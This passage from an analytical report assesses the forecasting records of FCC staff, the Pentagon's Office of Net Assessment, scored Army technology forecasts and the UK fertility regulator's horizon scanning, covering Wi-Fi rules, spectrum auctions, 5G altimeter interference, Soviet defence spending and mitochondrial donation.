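Marcus did not plan the rules with wireless networks in mind. In Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Where Did Wi-Fi and Bluetooth Come From*, he wrote that he would love to document that he had, but that in the early 1980s few people expected even wired networks to become widespread. Lemstra, Hayes and Groenewegen, in *The Innovation Journey of Wi-Fi*, likewise found that wireless networking was not on the FCC's radar when the work began. In *Wi‐Fi and Bluetooth*, Marcus (2009) described the aim as removing outdated technical rules and letting the market choose the products.

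The law professor John Blevins, as summarised in The Regulatory Review, rejects the idea that Wi-Fi was a "happy historical accident", because the FCC nurtured these bands for decades after 1985. These views are compatible, since the staff correctly identified a technology that would matter and a rule that stood in its way, without knowing what anyone would build. The other two suggestions Marcus made in 1979 have also done well, as 5G networks use both adaptive antennas and millimetre waves. Three out of three is a good record, but the list is short, Marcus recalled it himself, and he was already an expert in the field.

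The rule worked without a better forecast because being wrong would have done little harm. If nobody had used it, as some FCC staff feared, three bands already used by microwave ovens would have stayed as they were. The rule fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, at least until people owned millions of the devices. Marcus contrasts it with the European Union, which foresaw the demand for wireless networks a few years later and sponsored a standard for them, HiperLAN, that had little impact. The better forecast led to the worse result here, though two cases can't show that permitting new uses generally works better than planning for them.

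Marcus's career suffered after this success. Within six months of the vote, a reorganisation moved him to an ill-defined job in enforcement, where he stayed for about seven years. Lemstra and Hayes report that three senior managers also lost their posts, that someone tried to dismiss Marcus, and that the renamed engineering office took no similarly bold initiative for almost a decade. Their account relies heavily on Marcus, and his belief that industry hostility was the cause is hard to check. He eventually returned to work on millimetre waves, and TV Tech's *FCC Engineer Michael J. Marcus Honored by IEEE* records that he became the engineering office's associate chief for technology. He retired in 2004.

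### Selling licences

The FCC's economists worked in the Office of Plans and Policy, which published staff research as numbered working papers. In Working Paper 16, published in the month of the spread spectrum vote, Kwerel and Felker (1985) argued for auctioning licences. The economist Ronald Coase had already proposed selling frequencies in 1959, and by the early 1980s the FCC had suggested auctions for one minor radio service.

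When several companies wanted the same licence, the FCC either held a comparative hearing, in which lawyers argued over whose client was better qualified, or drew a winner by lottery. Both methods were wasteful. Suppose, for example, that a licence is worth $10 million to the company that would use it best, and a thousand people each spend $5,000 on a lottery application. Together they spend $5 million before anyone has built anything. The winner is probably a speculator, who sells the licence to the company for $9 million. In an auction, the company would outbid its rivals and pay the Treasury about what the licence was worth to the runner-up, and speculators would have no reason to apply.

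Kwerel and Felker looked only at how to choose among licence applicants, and took as fixed the rules on who could hold a licence and the rights that came with it. Coase had wanted a market in frequencies, which challenged the basis of the FCC's control. A commissioner could accept auctions on Kwerel and Felker's terms without agreeing with Coase about anything else.

The FCC could not act on the paper until Congress gave it authority to hold auctions in 1993. Congress did so in a budget act, so the prospect of revenue probably persuaded legislators more than the argument about efficiency did. For the first auction, in July 1994, FCC staff including Kwerel chose a new design on the advice of game theorists. Companies bid on all the licences at the same time, in rounds, so a company trying to assemble neighbouring areas could watch the prices and switch targets. The Congressional Budget Office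 estimated that auctions from 1994 to 1998 would raise $27.0 billion. Winslow's *FCC Plans Spending, Regulatory Fee Revenue Reductions in FY 2027* equates $2.8 billion with 1.2% of all auction revenue, which implies a total of more than $230 billion.

Kwerel was still in the office in 2001, when he and Strack explained in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* why auctions had proved better than hearings. He had helped carry out his own advice nine years after giving it.

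### *Digital Tornado*

*Digital Tornado* (Werbach, 1997) appeared as working paper number 29 in March 1997, when the internet was becoming a household service that ran over telephone lines. It covered three problems, which the Benton Institute's *Ten Years Ago... Digital Tornado* lists as legal, economic and public policy problems. The legal problem was that internet services did not fit the categories of communications law, which treated telephone, broadcasting and cable as separate businesses. The economic problem was that internet traffic was putting a new load on the telephone network, while the network's limits were holding back the internet. The policy problem was how far the government should be involved at all. Kevin Werbach, the FCC's counsel for new technology policy, advised restraint in applying telephone rules to the internet. He published under a disclaimer that the views were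 his own.

At the time, the telephone companies wanted internet providers to pay the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. The Commission provisionally decided against this in December 1996 and made the decision final in May 1997, two months after Werbach's paper came out. The paper at most strengthened the case for a decision the Commission was already inclined to make.

Werbach's legal warning has held up better. In 2002, five years after the paper, the FCC first ruled on how the law classified cable internet access. It changed its classification of broadband in 2015, 2017 and 2024, and a federal appeals court struck down the 2024 change in January 2025. Werbach foresaw what the dispute would be about, but no one at the FCC could settle it without a new statute.

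### Altimeters and the band next door

The FCC's best-documented late response concerned 5G interference with aircraft. A radio altimeter measures a plane's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, using frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. In February 2020 the Commission opened 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to mobile networks, leaving a 220 MHz gap that it considered wide enough. In October 2020 an aviation industry body warned that some altimeters would pick up 5G signals across the gap. The Commission still auctioned the mobile frequencies two months later, raising about $81 billion.

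In November 2021, a month before AT&T and Verizon planned to switch on their new 5G service, the Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety bulletin warning that the signals could interfere with aircraft altimeters. The companies postponed twice, then launched on 19 January 2022 with transmitters near many airports switched off. Several foreign airlines cancelled flights to the United States that week. Airlines spent the next year and a half fitting filters or new altimeters.

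The FCC's engineers knew about the question because aviation groups had raised it before the 2020 decision. They considered the studies submitted by interested parties and judged the risk to be low. They may have been right. 5G interference with altimeters has not caused an accident, but this is weak evidence because precautions were taken, and many countries that launched 5G without incident used lower power or frequencies further from those of altimeters. Still, two US agencies were disagreeing in public weeks before launch. The Pentagon's flight tests in the 1970s show that the government knew how to resolve such a question beforehand when it was willing to pay for the tests.

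The problem was familiar by then. In 2011 the FCC gave conditional approval to LightSquared, a company that wanted to build a mobile network in frequencies next to those of GPS. Tests then showed that its signals would interfere with many GPS receivers, and the Commission moved to withdraw approval in February 2012. In 2013 its Technological Advisory Council, a group of outside engineers that has advised it since 1998, published a proposal for preventing such disputes, under which the FCC would state in advance how much interference from neighbouring bands a receiver must tolerate before its owner could complain. The Commission didn't issue a policy statement on the subject until 2023, after the altimeter dispute. It will soon face the question again, because in 2025 Congress ordered it to auction at least another 100 MHz between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz, next to the band the altimeters use.

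An outside council gives a regulator expertise that it could not afford to hire, though its members' employers often have a stake in its conclusions. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2004), a review of the agency's advisory committees, found that most members came from industry, consulting, advocacy groups and government, and recommended a better process for appointing them. The council's work on receivers suggests that such members can still see a problem clearly. But someone on the staff has to urge the commissioners to take up the idea, as Marcus did with the MITRE study.

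### A shrinking staff

The FCC's staff peaked at 2,015 in 2003. Government Executive's *Report says size of FCC staff decreased steadily during past decade* (2010) states that the agency lost 10% of its engineers and 14% of its economists in the five years to 2008, and attributes this to uncompetitive pay and poor planning. The underlying audit, GAO's *FCC Management* (2009), found that many of those who remained would soon be eligible to retire, and that the agency had set no targets for the expertise it needed.

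The auditors also found that some chairmen had restricted other commissioners' access to staff analysis, and they heard concerns about the chairman's ability to influence the engineering and planning offices. In response, the FCC reviewed the two offices' roles, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

In December 2018 the Commission opened an Office of Economics and Analytics, which absorbed the old planning office and brought together economists who had worked in different bureaus. It runs the auctions and continues to publish the working papers. Having a single office makes it harder for a bureau chief to ignore an economist, but the chairman still chooses the office's head.

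Cuts have since reached the whole agency. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Touts Job Cuts, Savings Ahead of Congressional Hearing* (2025) reported 1,383 full-time staff in late April 2025, down 78 since the previous autumn. The budget plan for fiscal 2027 would leave 1,294, which is 36% below the peak. These totals do not separate engineers from lawyers, but Communications Daily's *FCC Hit by Wave of Retirements Some Raise Brain Drain Concerns* (2025) reported that industry officials were worried about engineers leaving even before the current administration took office. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Communications Daily that Congress's refusal to expand funding had already made recruiting hard.

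### Answers to the four questions

The staff identified a useful technology, a better way to assign licences and a gap in the law, and all three mattered. But these are the famous cases. The two working papers come from a series that had reached number 29 by 1997, and a fair assessment would have to cover the other 27. Such an assessment is possible because the series is public, numbered and dated.

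The warnings came early:

| Staff work | Published | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales's study for Marcus | December 1980 | First Wi-Fi standard, 1997 | About 16 years |
| Kwerel and Felker on auctions | May 1985 | First auction, July 1994 | 9 years |
| Werbach on the internet | March 1997 | First ruling on cable internet, 2002 | 5 years |

The spread spectrum rule came 12 years before the first Wi-Fi standard, so regulatory lag was in effect negative. The nine-year lag for auctions was mostly due to how long Congress took to act.

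The Commission took up advice most readily when it could act alone and had a chairman who wanted to deregulate. Marcus's proposal suited Ferris, a Democrat, and then Fowler, a Republican, so it survived a change of party that might have ended it. The council's proposal on receivers would have burdened the companies that made or used them, and it waited a decade. The sample is small, but it suggests that the Commission accepts advice to remove a rule more easily than advice to add one.

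The FCC hired Marcus from the defence world and drew further expertise from MITRE, game theorists and its advisory council. Marcus's recruitment owed much to chance, since the Army had seated its guests alphabetically, which put him next to Lukasik. He wrote in 2010 that the agency had not commissioned a study of technical policy options like MITRE's since 1980 unless Congress ordered one.

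## Defence: the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and the Army's scored forecasts

The Office of Net Assessment advised the US secretary of defence and was not a regulator. It is included here because its staff, like those of the regulators' units, had the task of warning a decision maker early, and because few government foresight units have lasted as long or provoked as much argument. Andrew Marshall, its first director, ran it from its opening in 1973 until he retired in 2015 at the age of 93. Most of its work is secret, so debate about it rests on a few well-known judgements. There is better evidence on whether anyone can forecast military technology decades ahead, because two groups of researchers have scored published forecasts.

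### Comparing two rivals

A net assessment is a long-range comparison of two rivals' strengths and weaknesses, including how each is changing. Intelligence agencies study foreign forces and American planners study their own, but neither usually asks how the two will compare in twenty years, which is the question Marshall's staff tried to answer.

Marshall's argument about bombers shows how net assessment differed from counting weapons. The Soviet Union had long borders, and its leaders feared a surprise air attack. Marshall argued that as long as the United States kept bombers that could fly in low, the Soviets would go on buying radars and interceptors, which could not attack anyone. A bomber that might never reach its target could therefore be a good purchase if it made the Soviets spend more than it cost, though a count of the targets it could destroy would not show this.

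*The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an article by Andrew Krepinevich posted by the Washington think tank CNAS, traces the Office of Net Assessment to an agreement between Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, then secretaries of state and defence. Krepinevich, who had served in the office, says staff sent their findings straight to the Pentagon's leaders so that other departments could not block or dilute them. Andrew Marshall, the office's longtime director, wanted the findings to describe the military competition and usually left the secretary of defence to choose the remedy, so it is hard to trace decisions back to his advice.

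### The burden of Soviet military spending

In the early 1970s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent 6 to 8% of its national output on its military. Marshall and Schlesinger, former colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thought the figure was too low. Marshall suspected that the CIA was underestimating the spending and overestimating the economy, and both errors would lower the estimated share. In an invented example, an analyst who puts spending at 13 in an economy of 100 gets a share of 13%, but if the true values are 18 and 75, the share is 24%.

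In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet GNP spent on defence to 11 to 13%, after learning that Soviet weapons cost about twice as many roubles as it had assumed. It did not change its count of the weapons. Some people in Washington took the new figure as proof of a growing threat, although it mainly meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than Americans had thought. By the 1980s the CIA's figure had reached 15 to 17%, and Andrew Marshall, the head of the Office of Net Assessment, believed the true share was a fifth or more.

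Admirers credit Marshall with seeing an economic weakness that the United States could exploit by making the arms race more expensive. The CIA's defenders reply that the agency corrected itself using its own evidence, and that the highest estimates included costs nobody could measure. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 1990 that the military took 18% of national income. The Soviet definition of national income left out most services, so the military's share of output would have been lower by Western measures. If his figure was complete, which many people doubted, Marshall was right about the direction of the CIA's error, but the agency's later estimates were closer than his. Economists disagree about how much military spending contributed to the Soviet collapse in 1991, so the collapse doesn't settle the debate.

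### Precision weapons and sensors

Around 1980 Soviet officers began to write that accurate long-range weapons, linked to sensors that could find targets far behind the front, might soon do the work of small nuclear weapons. Marshall's staff concluded from these articles that the Soviets had understood the importance of American technology before most Americans had. In 1992 Krepinevich, then an Army officer on the staff, argued in *The Military-Technical Revolution: A Preliminary Assessment* that precision weapons, sensors and computer networks would together change how armies fight, and that the advantage would go to whichever country reorganised its forces around them. The usual precedent was Germany's defeat of France in 1940 with tanks, aircraft and radios that both sides had.

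The prediction about weapons came true. Guided weapons made up about 8% of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the Gulf War of 1991, and about two thirds in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. But Krepinevich was writing after the Gulf War, when television had already shown guided bombs hitting their targets. The claim about reorganisation was more original but is harder to check, since no one can say exactly when an army has reorganised enough.

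Critics doubted that technology was as decisive as the office believed. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War were so low because new weapons had met badly trained Iraqi troops who made serious mistakes. The 2003 Iraq war seemed to support both sides, since American forces took Baghdad in three weeks but then spent years fighting insurgents armed with roadside bombs. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, notes the complaint that the office too often ignored the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan while they were being fought.

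### China

In the 1990s many American officials expected China to become a cooperative power as it joined the world economy. Krepinevich writes that Marshall's staff concluded instead that China's leaders meant to build the forces needed to overturn the American-led order. The Pentagon's published strategy made competition with China and Russia its first priority in 2018, so the lead time was about two decades.

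This is the office's best-known success, but there are two reasons not to give it full credit. The account comes from a former staff member who was arguing against the office's closure. The office's job was also to compare the United States with its strongest rival, so it was always likely to settle on China after the Soviet Union collapsed. Judging how much skill was involved would require knowing which other countries the staff worried about in those years and how they ranked them.

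Air-Sea Battle, a concept for a war in the western Pacific, combined the office's work on China and on precision weapons. The war would open with a "blinding campaign", in which stealthy bombers and submarines destroyed China's long-range radars, followed by a larger naval assault. The Pentagon set up a small office to develop the concept in 2011 and dropped the name in 2015. Critics feared that strikes on the Chinese mainland could lead to nuclear war. A planner can accept the warning about China and still reject the plan, so the arguments over Air-Sea Battle are weak evidence of whether Marshall's staff had assessed China correctly.

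### Secrecy, patrons and closure

Few people could check the office's work at the time. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, wrote that many of its products were highly secret and that some went to "only one or two consumers". Secrecy let staff warn a defence secretary frankly without the warning reaching a rival or a newspaper, but it also prevents outsiders from separating correct warnings from false alarms. The office's published ideas, such as the claim that warfare was entering a revolution, were often too general to score.

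The office had about a dozen civilians and officers and $10 million to $20 million a year, a tiny share of the Pentagon's budget. Much of the money paid for outside research. The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025), a note by one contractor, lists a July 2003 study for Marshall on Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese military doctrine. Such contracts gave the office access to specialists it could not have employed. They also gave some think tanks a financial interest in the office's survival, and many of its public defenders came from them.

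The office's influence depended on the secretary of defense. Schlesinger had known Marshall for years, and Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on him in the early 2000s for ideas about fighting with speed, precision and surveillance. When Marshall retired, Ashton Carter chose a successor, James Baker, who would also assess near-term threats. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the office's reputation after that still came from Marshall.

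On 13 March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), he used his memo to reassign its staff, end its contracts and ask for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it around his priorities. The month before, Senator Chuck Grassley, who called the office wasteful and ineffective, had asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007. Scoring the office would require roughly that information. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, warned that the closure would shift the Pentagon's attention to short-term priorities and weaken its analysis of Chinese strategy.

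In October 2025 Hegseth restored the office at a lower rank and with a smaller budget. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), updated in June 2026, still lists both the office and its director's post as disestablished. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) Perhaps the restored office no longer has a director senior enough to appear on the list.

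### Scoring forecasts for the year 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti, the chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, tested published forecasts. They chose five publications from 1990 to 2000 that described the military technology of 2020, including a think tank's report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They called the predictions in Krepinevich's 1992 assessment "insightful and prescient", but left it out because he had not specified by when they should come true.

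Kott and Perconti drew 81 statements from the five sources, such as "a mortar round will be precision guided". They dropped vague statements and most of the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Ten senior Army scientists independently judged the statements in their own fields. A statement counted as true if someone anywhere in the world had built and successfully tested the system, put it on sale or used it in operations, even experimentally. Each statement received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements.

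The average score was 0.76. By another measure, 66 of the 81 statements, or 81%, were at least half true. Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about machines and weapons:

| Kind of forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
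| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

An earlier study of forecasts for the year 2000 had found a similar gap, and its author suggested that computing was easier to predict because its costs had been falling steadily. The weapons at the bottom of the table may also have scored badly because the forecasters disagreed. Two sources predicted that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and a third predicted that no aircraft or vehicles would carry laser weapons. Another pair of statements conflicted over electromagnetic guns, which fire projectiles using electric current instead of gunpowder. At most one statement in each pair could be true, and the two pairs made up four of the nine statements in that category.

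A score of 0.76 is impressive for forecasts made 20 years or more ahead, but the test was lenient. Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded, counting a forecast as successful only if the event happened near the predicted date, within six years either way for a forecast 20 years out. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by the end of the forecast period. Some forecasts were also safe, such as one source's 1996 prediction that cruise missiles would be stealthy, when the US Air Force already had such a missile in service.

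Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that nobody predicted, though they consider a miss as serious as a false alarm. Their figure is therefore closer to a measure of how often predictions came true than of how many developments forecasters predicted. They also ran a laboratory that depends on Congress funding long-term research, and they concluded that long-term forecasts are accurate enough to guide such spending.

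### The Army's STAR 21 report

The scoring of the National Research Council's *STAR 21* (1992) counted misses as well as hits. The council organises expert studies for the government, and in March 1988 the Army asked it which technologies would matter most to ground warfare in the 21st century. The forecasters were an outside committee, unlike Marshall's in-house staff. They drew on 18 supporting reports and looked about 15 years ahead for most technologies and 30 for broad research trends.

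In 2008 the Army's chief scientist wanted to know how well they had done. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army’s STAR21*, interviewed the Army's senior scientists, mostly by telephone or email. The experts graded each section from A to F and sorted topics into five groups. A count of the review's lists gives these totals, which come to slightly more than its stated 104 topics because a few topics appear twice:

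| Verdict in 2008 | Topics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | 26% |
| Progress was faster than forecast | 6 | 6% |
| Progress was slower than forecast | 27 | 25% |
| Wrong | 23 | 22% |
| Missed entirely | 22 | 21% |

The overall grade was C. Of the 19 sections, ten earned a B, seven a C and two, both on manufacturing, a D. About a third of the forecasts were right. Lyons and his colleagues put the share at about a quarter because they counted 22 topics that the forecasts had missed as predictions.

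The committee foresaw the networked battlefield, faster computers and sensors for biological agents. It was too optimistic about electromagnetic guns and automatic target recognition, and wrong to expect that soldiers would manufacture spare parts near the front. Some forecasts failed because the wars changed. The committee was thinking of enemy tanks and aircraft and did not anticipate that the Army would need robots to deal with roadside bombs.

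The Army forecast's worst omissions were the World Wide Web, the spread of personal computers connected to it, and wireless communication. The Air Force's forecast, finished three years later, did describe the internet and wireless networks, but by then the public was already using web browsers. Lyons and his colleagues concluded that forecasting much beyond five years is hard in fast-moving fields. They recommended that such studies take no more than 18 months, since the Army's had taken about four years while its subject changed.

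Kott and Perconti found that forecasters were most accurate about information technology, yet STAR 21's largest misses were in the same field. Forecasters were usually right when they predicted that computers would keep getting faster and cheaper, but it was much harder to foresee what people would do with cheap computers once they had connected them. A unit can therefore have an excellent score on its forecasts in a field and still miss the most important development there.

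The graders had weaknesses too. Most worked from a summary of STAR 21, so they marked some topics, such as very small drones, as missed when the committee had covered them elsewhere. They also wrote that RISC, a simplified design for computer processors, "came and went", though most mobile phones then ran on RISC chips. They judged that the committee had expected too much of neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples, because the Army was barely using them in 2008. That was fair for a 15-year forecast. But neural networks now underlie most artificial intelligence, so the Army would have made a serious mistake if the review had led it to lose interest in them.

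### Answers to the four questions

Marshall's staff were right about China and precision weapons, and at least partly right about the Soviet economy. Long insurgencies look like their clearest miss, though they may have anticipated them in a secret paper. Nobody outside the Pentagon can count their false alarms. Between about a seventh and about three quarters of published forecasts of technology more than ten years ahead came true, depending on the forecasters and on how strict the test was. The office's full record is therefore probably worse than its famous cases.

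The warning about China was early enough to shape a generation of weapons, which can take 20 years to develop. The 1992 assessment came about a decade before most of the weapons American aircraft used were guided. STAR 21 was early on many subjects but appeared just too soon to include the Web.

Rumsfeld's reliance on Marshall is the strongest evidence that decision-makers used this work, although he already wanted a faster and lighter military when he took office. STAR 21 fed into the Army's main plan for science and technology. The laboratory scientists who reviewed it in 2008 said such studies taught them little about their own fields but helped them justify their budgets to senior officers. That benefit gives laboratories a reason to welcome optimistic forecasts.

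Marshall directed the office for 41 years, which allowed him to pursue a question for decades and train people who carried his methods elsewhere. His long tenure also made the office easy to identify with him, and because it reported directly to the secretary, it had few other protectors. Hegseth needed only a memo to close it, whereas closing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office would take an act of Congress.

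## Embryology: horizon scanning at the UK fertility regulator

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses British fertility clinics and every British laboratory that experiments on human embryos. Parliament created it through a 1990 Act, following the advice of a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. HFEA staff often find that only Parliament can make the change they think necessary, whereas Andrew Marshall's staff could take a warning straight to a defence secretary with the power to act on it. The HFEA's work is far easier to judge than Marshall's, because it publishes its lists of emerging topics, the reasons for each ranking and the minutes of the relevant meetings.

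### The yearly cycle

The HFEA began horizon scanning in 2004 and recruited an international panel to help. BioNews, a news service run by the charity Progress Educational Trust, reported that the members included fertility doctors from the United States and Belgium and stem cell scientists from Britain, Australia and Japan. Suzi Leather, who chaired the HFEA, wanted an idea of what would be happening in five to ten years. She also expected the panel to inform Parliament's coming revision of the 1990 Act.

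HFEA staff gather topics from journals, conferences and experts, who meet once a year at the main European fertility conference. Each February staff rank the topics for the Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee, which advises the HFEA's board. The committee agrees the ranking and a plan of work, and staff then give the committee a literature review on each priority topic every two or three years.

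The HFEA's *Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee (SCAAC)* (2026) sets out five tests for prioritising topics. Staff ask whether a topic falls within the HFEA's remit, whether it could reach clinics within three years, whether many patients would want it, whether it is technically feasible, and whether it raises ethical issues or public interest. A topic within the remit that passes two of the other tests should rank as high priority. In 2026 staff proposed nine high-priority and five medium-priority topics, and kept a "watching brief" on five more.

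The rankings do not always follow the rule. Long-term freezing of eggs and embryos passed all five tests but ranked only as medium. Embryo models made from stem cells fell outside the remit and should have ranked no higher than medium, but staff put them at the top because the models mattered to the HFEA's campaign for a new law. Staff are open about weighing other factors, and their choices look sensible, but an outsider could not reproduce the list from the tests alone.

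The three-year test also favours developments much closer than the ones Leather had in mind. All nine topics that ranked high in 2017 still had some place in the HFEA's work in 2026, and several, such as injecting a single sperm into an egg, were already routine treatments in 2017. Scanning during 2025 produced no new topics. Much of the cycle is therefore spent monitoring known subjects, which a regulator needs to do but which gives little early warning. The committee also advised staff not to target journals in other languages, reasoning that good research would later appear in English. This saves work but reduces lead time somewhat.

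### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own. A child inherits this DNA from its mother, and faults in it can cause severe disease in the brain, heart and muscles. In pronuclear transfer, embryologists fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's. In maternal spindle transfer, they make the exchange before fertilisation. Either way, the child gets its nuclear DNA from its parents and nearly all its mitochondria from the donor. A few faulty mitochondria come along with the nuclear DNA, so the treatment lowers the risk of disease but does not remove it.

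| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The HFEA licenses research on the technique at Newcastle University |
| 2008 | Parliament bans altered eggs and embryos from treatment, but lets ministers make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease |
| 2011, 2013, 2014 | Expert panels review the science for the HFEA |
| February 2015 | Parliament approves regulations, which take effect in October |
| November 2016 | A fourth review recommends cautious use |
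| December 2016 | The HFEA's board agrees to accept applications |
| March 2017 | The Newcastle clinic receives the first licence |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team reports eight births |

Seven of the 22 women who had undergone pronuclear transfer gave birth to the eight babies, who included a pair of identical twins. None of the babies showed signs of mitochondrial disease. The HFEA had confirmed the first births, fewer than five, in May 2023.

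The HFEA had ten years' notice from the research licence before the treatment became lawful, and about 18 before it confirmed a birth. The British rules took effect before the world's first reported birth from spindle transfer, which came in 2016 after a New York team treated the mother in Mexico.

The horizon scanners deserve only part of the credit. Anyone in Britain who wants to experiment on a human embryo must first apply to the HFEA, so the Newcastle application itself gave the HFEA early warning of a kind few regulators get. It is also unclear whether the panel's advice influenced the power Parliament created in 2008, though one of the panel's purposes was to inform that revision of the law.

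The expert reviews had a clearer effect. *Prioritisation of horizon scanning issues* (Quinn, 2017) describes how the 2014 panel recommended specific further experiments, and how the board refused to take applications until experts considered the techniques safe and effective enough. When research groups published new results in 2016, the panel met again to check them against its earlier list. Some results were worrying because the faulty mitochondrial DNA had increased over time in a minority of stem cell lines. The panel still recommended treatment for carefully selected patients, and the board approved it only for cases where testing embryos for the disease was unsuitable or unlikely to work. Each delay had a stated reason and a condition that would end it, though affected families could reasonably complain about how long the process took.

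The 2008 power also mattered because it let ministers use regulations, which each House of Parliament accepts or rejects in a single vote. A new Act needs a place in the government's programme and then has to go through months of amendment.

### Eggs, sperm and embryo models

Scientists hope to grow human eggs and sperm from other cells, such as skin cells turned into stem cells. This could let people who produce no eggs or sperm have genetically related children, and two men or two women have a child related to both. In 2023 researchers reported mice with two biological fathers. A 2026 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies the ethics of biology and medicine, cites a prediction that viable lab-grown human eggs and sperm were about seven years away.

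The HFEA's staff noticed lab-grown eggs and sperm early and then gave them less attention. *Prioritisation of issues identified through the horizon scanning process* (Rajakumar, 2014) used them as an example of a topic that needed continuing monitoring. The topic was not on the high-priority list in 2017, and Halai (2020) listed it as neither a high nor a medium priority. The HFEA (2022) then made it a high priority, and it has remained one. Changes to the ranking tests don't explain the gap, because the answers staff gave in 2026 would also have qualified the topic under the 2017 and 2020 rules. The lapse probably did no harm, because the Act allows clinics to treat patients only with eggs and sperm that come from ovaries and testes, and lab-grown ones remain banned until Parliament decides otherwise.

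Embryo models present the opposite problem, because the Act does not cover them. The models, which scientists grow from stem cells without an egg or sperm, imitate early embryos and could help explain miscarriage. Staff already ranked them high in February 2020, under the name "synthetic human entities with embryo like features". Halai noted that the list had no new entries that year, so they must have been added earlier. In February 2023 the committee held a session on them with Peter Rugg-Gunn of the Babraham Institute, a research centre near Cambridge. Later that year several high-profile research papers drew newspaper attention to the models, and the Guardian called for a new Warnock committee.

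This was a hit with more than three years' lead time, but the HFEA could not license or inspect the work. In 2024 the Progress Educational Trust and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published a voluntary code for research on embryo models. Its drafters rejected a fixed time limit because different models grow at different speeds and can skip stages of development. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to state that the models are not embryos, ban anyone from implanting them, and set up a trial scheme for flexible oversight. It opposes extending the embryo rules to them because a similar interpretation of the law in Australia effectively halted the research there.

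### Embryo scores from abroad

Some American companies offer polygenic scoring of embryos, which combines many small genetic differences to estimate the risk of diseases such as diabetes or to predict height and intelligence. The HFEA had ranked new embryo tests as a high priority since at least 2017, and in June 2024 its advisory committee judged that polygenic scoring was not ready for use. Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, writes in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that the committee reached this view because the added risk of disease is small in most cases, and because patients who reject embryos over a score have fewer left to try, which lowers their chance of a baby.

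The board confirmed in September 2025 that the test was unlawful. The Act permits testing for a serious condition only where there is a particular risk of it, usually because the family is known to carry it. But some patients had got round the ban. British clinics may check whether an embryo has the right number of chromosomes, and the latest versions of this check often sequence the whole genome. Two patients at the Avenues clinic in London obtained the raw data and sent it to an American company for scoring. BioNews credits the clinic's founder, Cristina Hickman, with bringing the problem to the HFEA and the press. The committee had assessed the technology correctly, but the HFEA learned of this use of it from a clinic.

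Hickman argues in an article for BioNews that the ban cannot work, because clinics' consent forms routinely ask which embryo a patient would prefer and patients need not say why. She says a laboratory would have broken the law by refusing her patients their data, and that the ban leaves them to interpret the scores without a doctor's help. The HFEA answers that a clinician who knowingly chooses an embryo by its score acts unlawfully, wherever the scoring took place. Its lawyers add that data nobody may use for treatment decisions in Britain is not the patient's personal data, so patients have no automatic right to it.

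According to the minutes in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026), the board agreed in May to publish a clear statement of that position. If the courts accept the argument, the statement may stop laboratories from handing over data, but it does nothing about a patient who already has a score and does not disclose it. Hickman wants Parliament to legalise scoring for health risks and ban it for intelligence and cosmetic traits. Thompson says that only Parliament could make such a change and that the evidence does not yet support one.

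### Waiting for a new Act

In 2023 the HFEA asked the government to modernise the Act. It proposed stronger powers over clinics, simpler consent rules, earlier access to information about donors, and more flexibility to deal with new science. A discussion paper for its law reform group, HFEA (2022), had already suggested using mitochondrial donation as a model. Under this approach, Parliament could commit in the Act to reviewing a limit as science advanced, and leave any change to regulations.

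The paper applied this idea to the rule that scientists must destroy research embryos by 14 days. For decades the limit made little practical difference, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Now scientists can, and they stop because the law requires it. The HFEA has since recommended a longer limit.

The board then worked out its position on particular technologies. The agenda in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2025) set aside 45 minutes each for decisions on embryo models and on lab-grown eggs and sperm. By then the main obstacle to reform was parliamentary time. The 2026 King's Speech, which lists the government's planned bills, left out the HFEA's reforms, and the HFEA's chair, Julia Chain, told the board in May that this was disappointing. Parliament last overhauled the Act in 2008, so the HFEA is applying 18-year-old rules to techniques that its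 staff have been describing for much of that time.

### Borrowed experts

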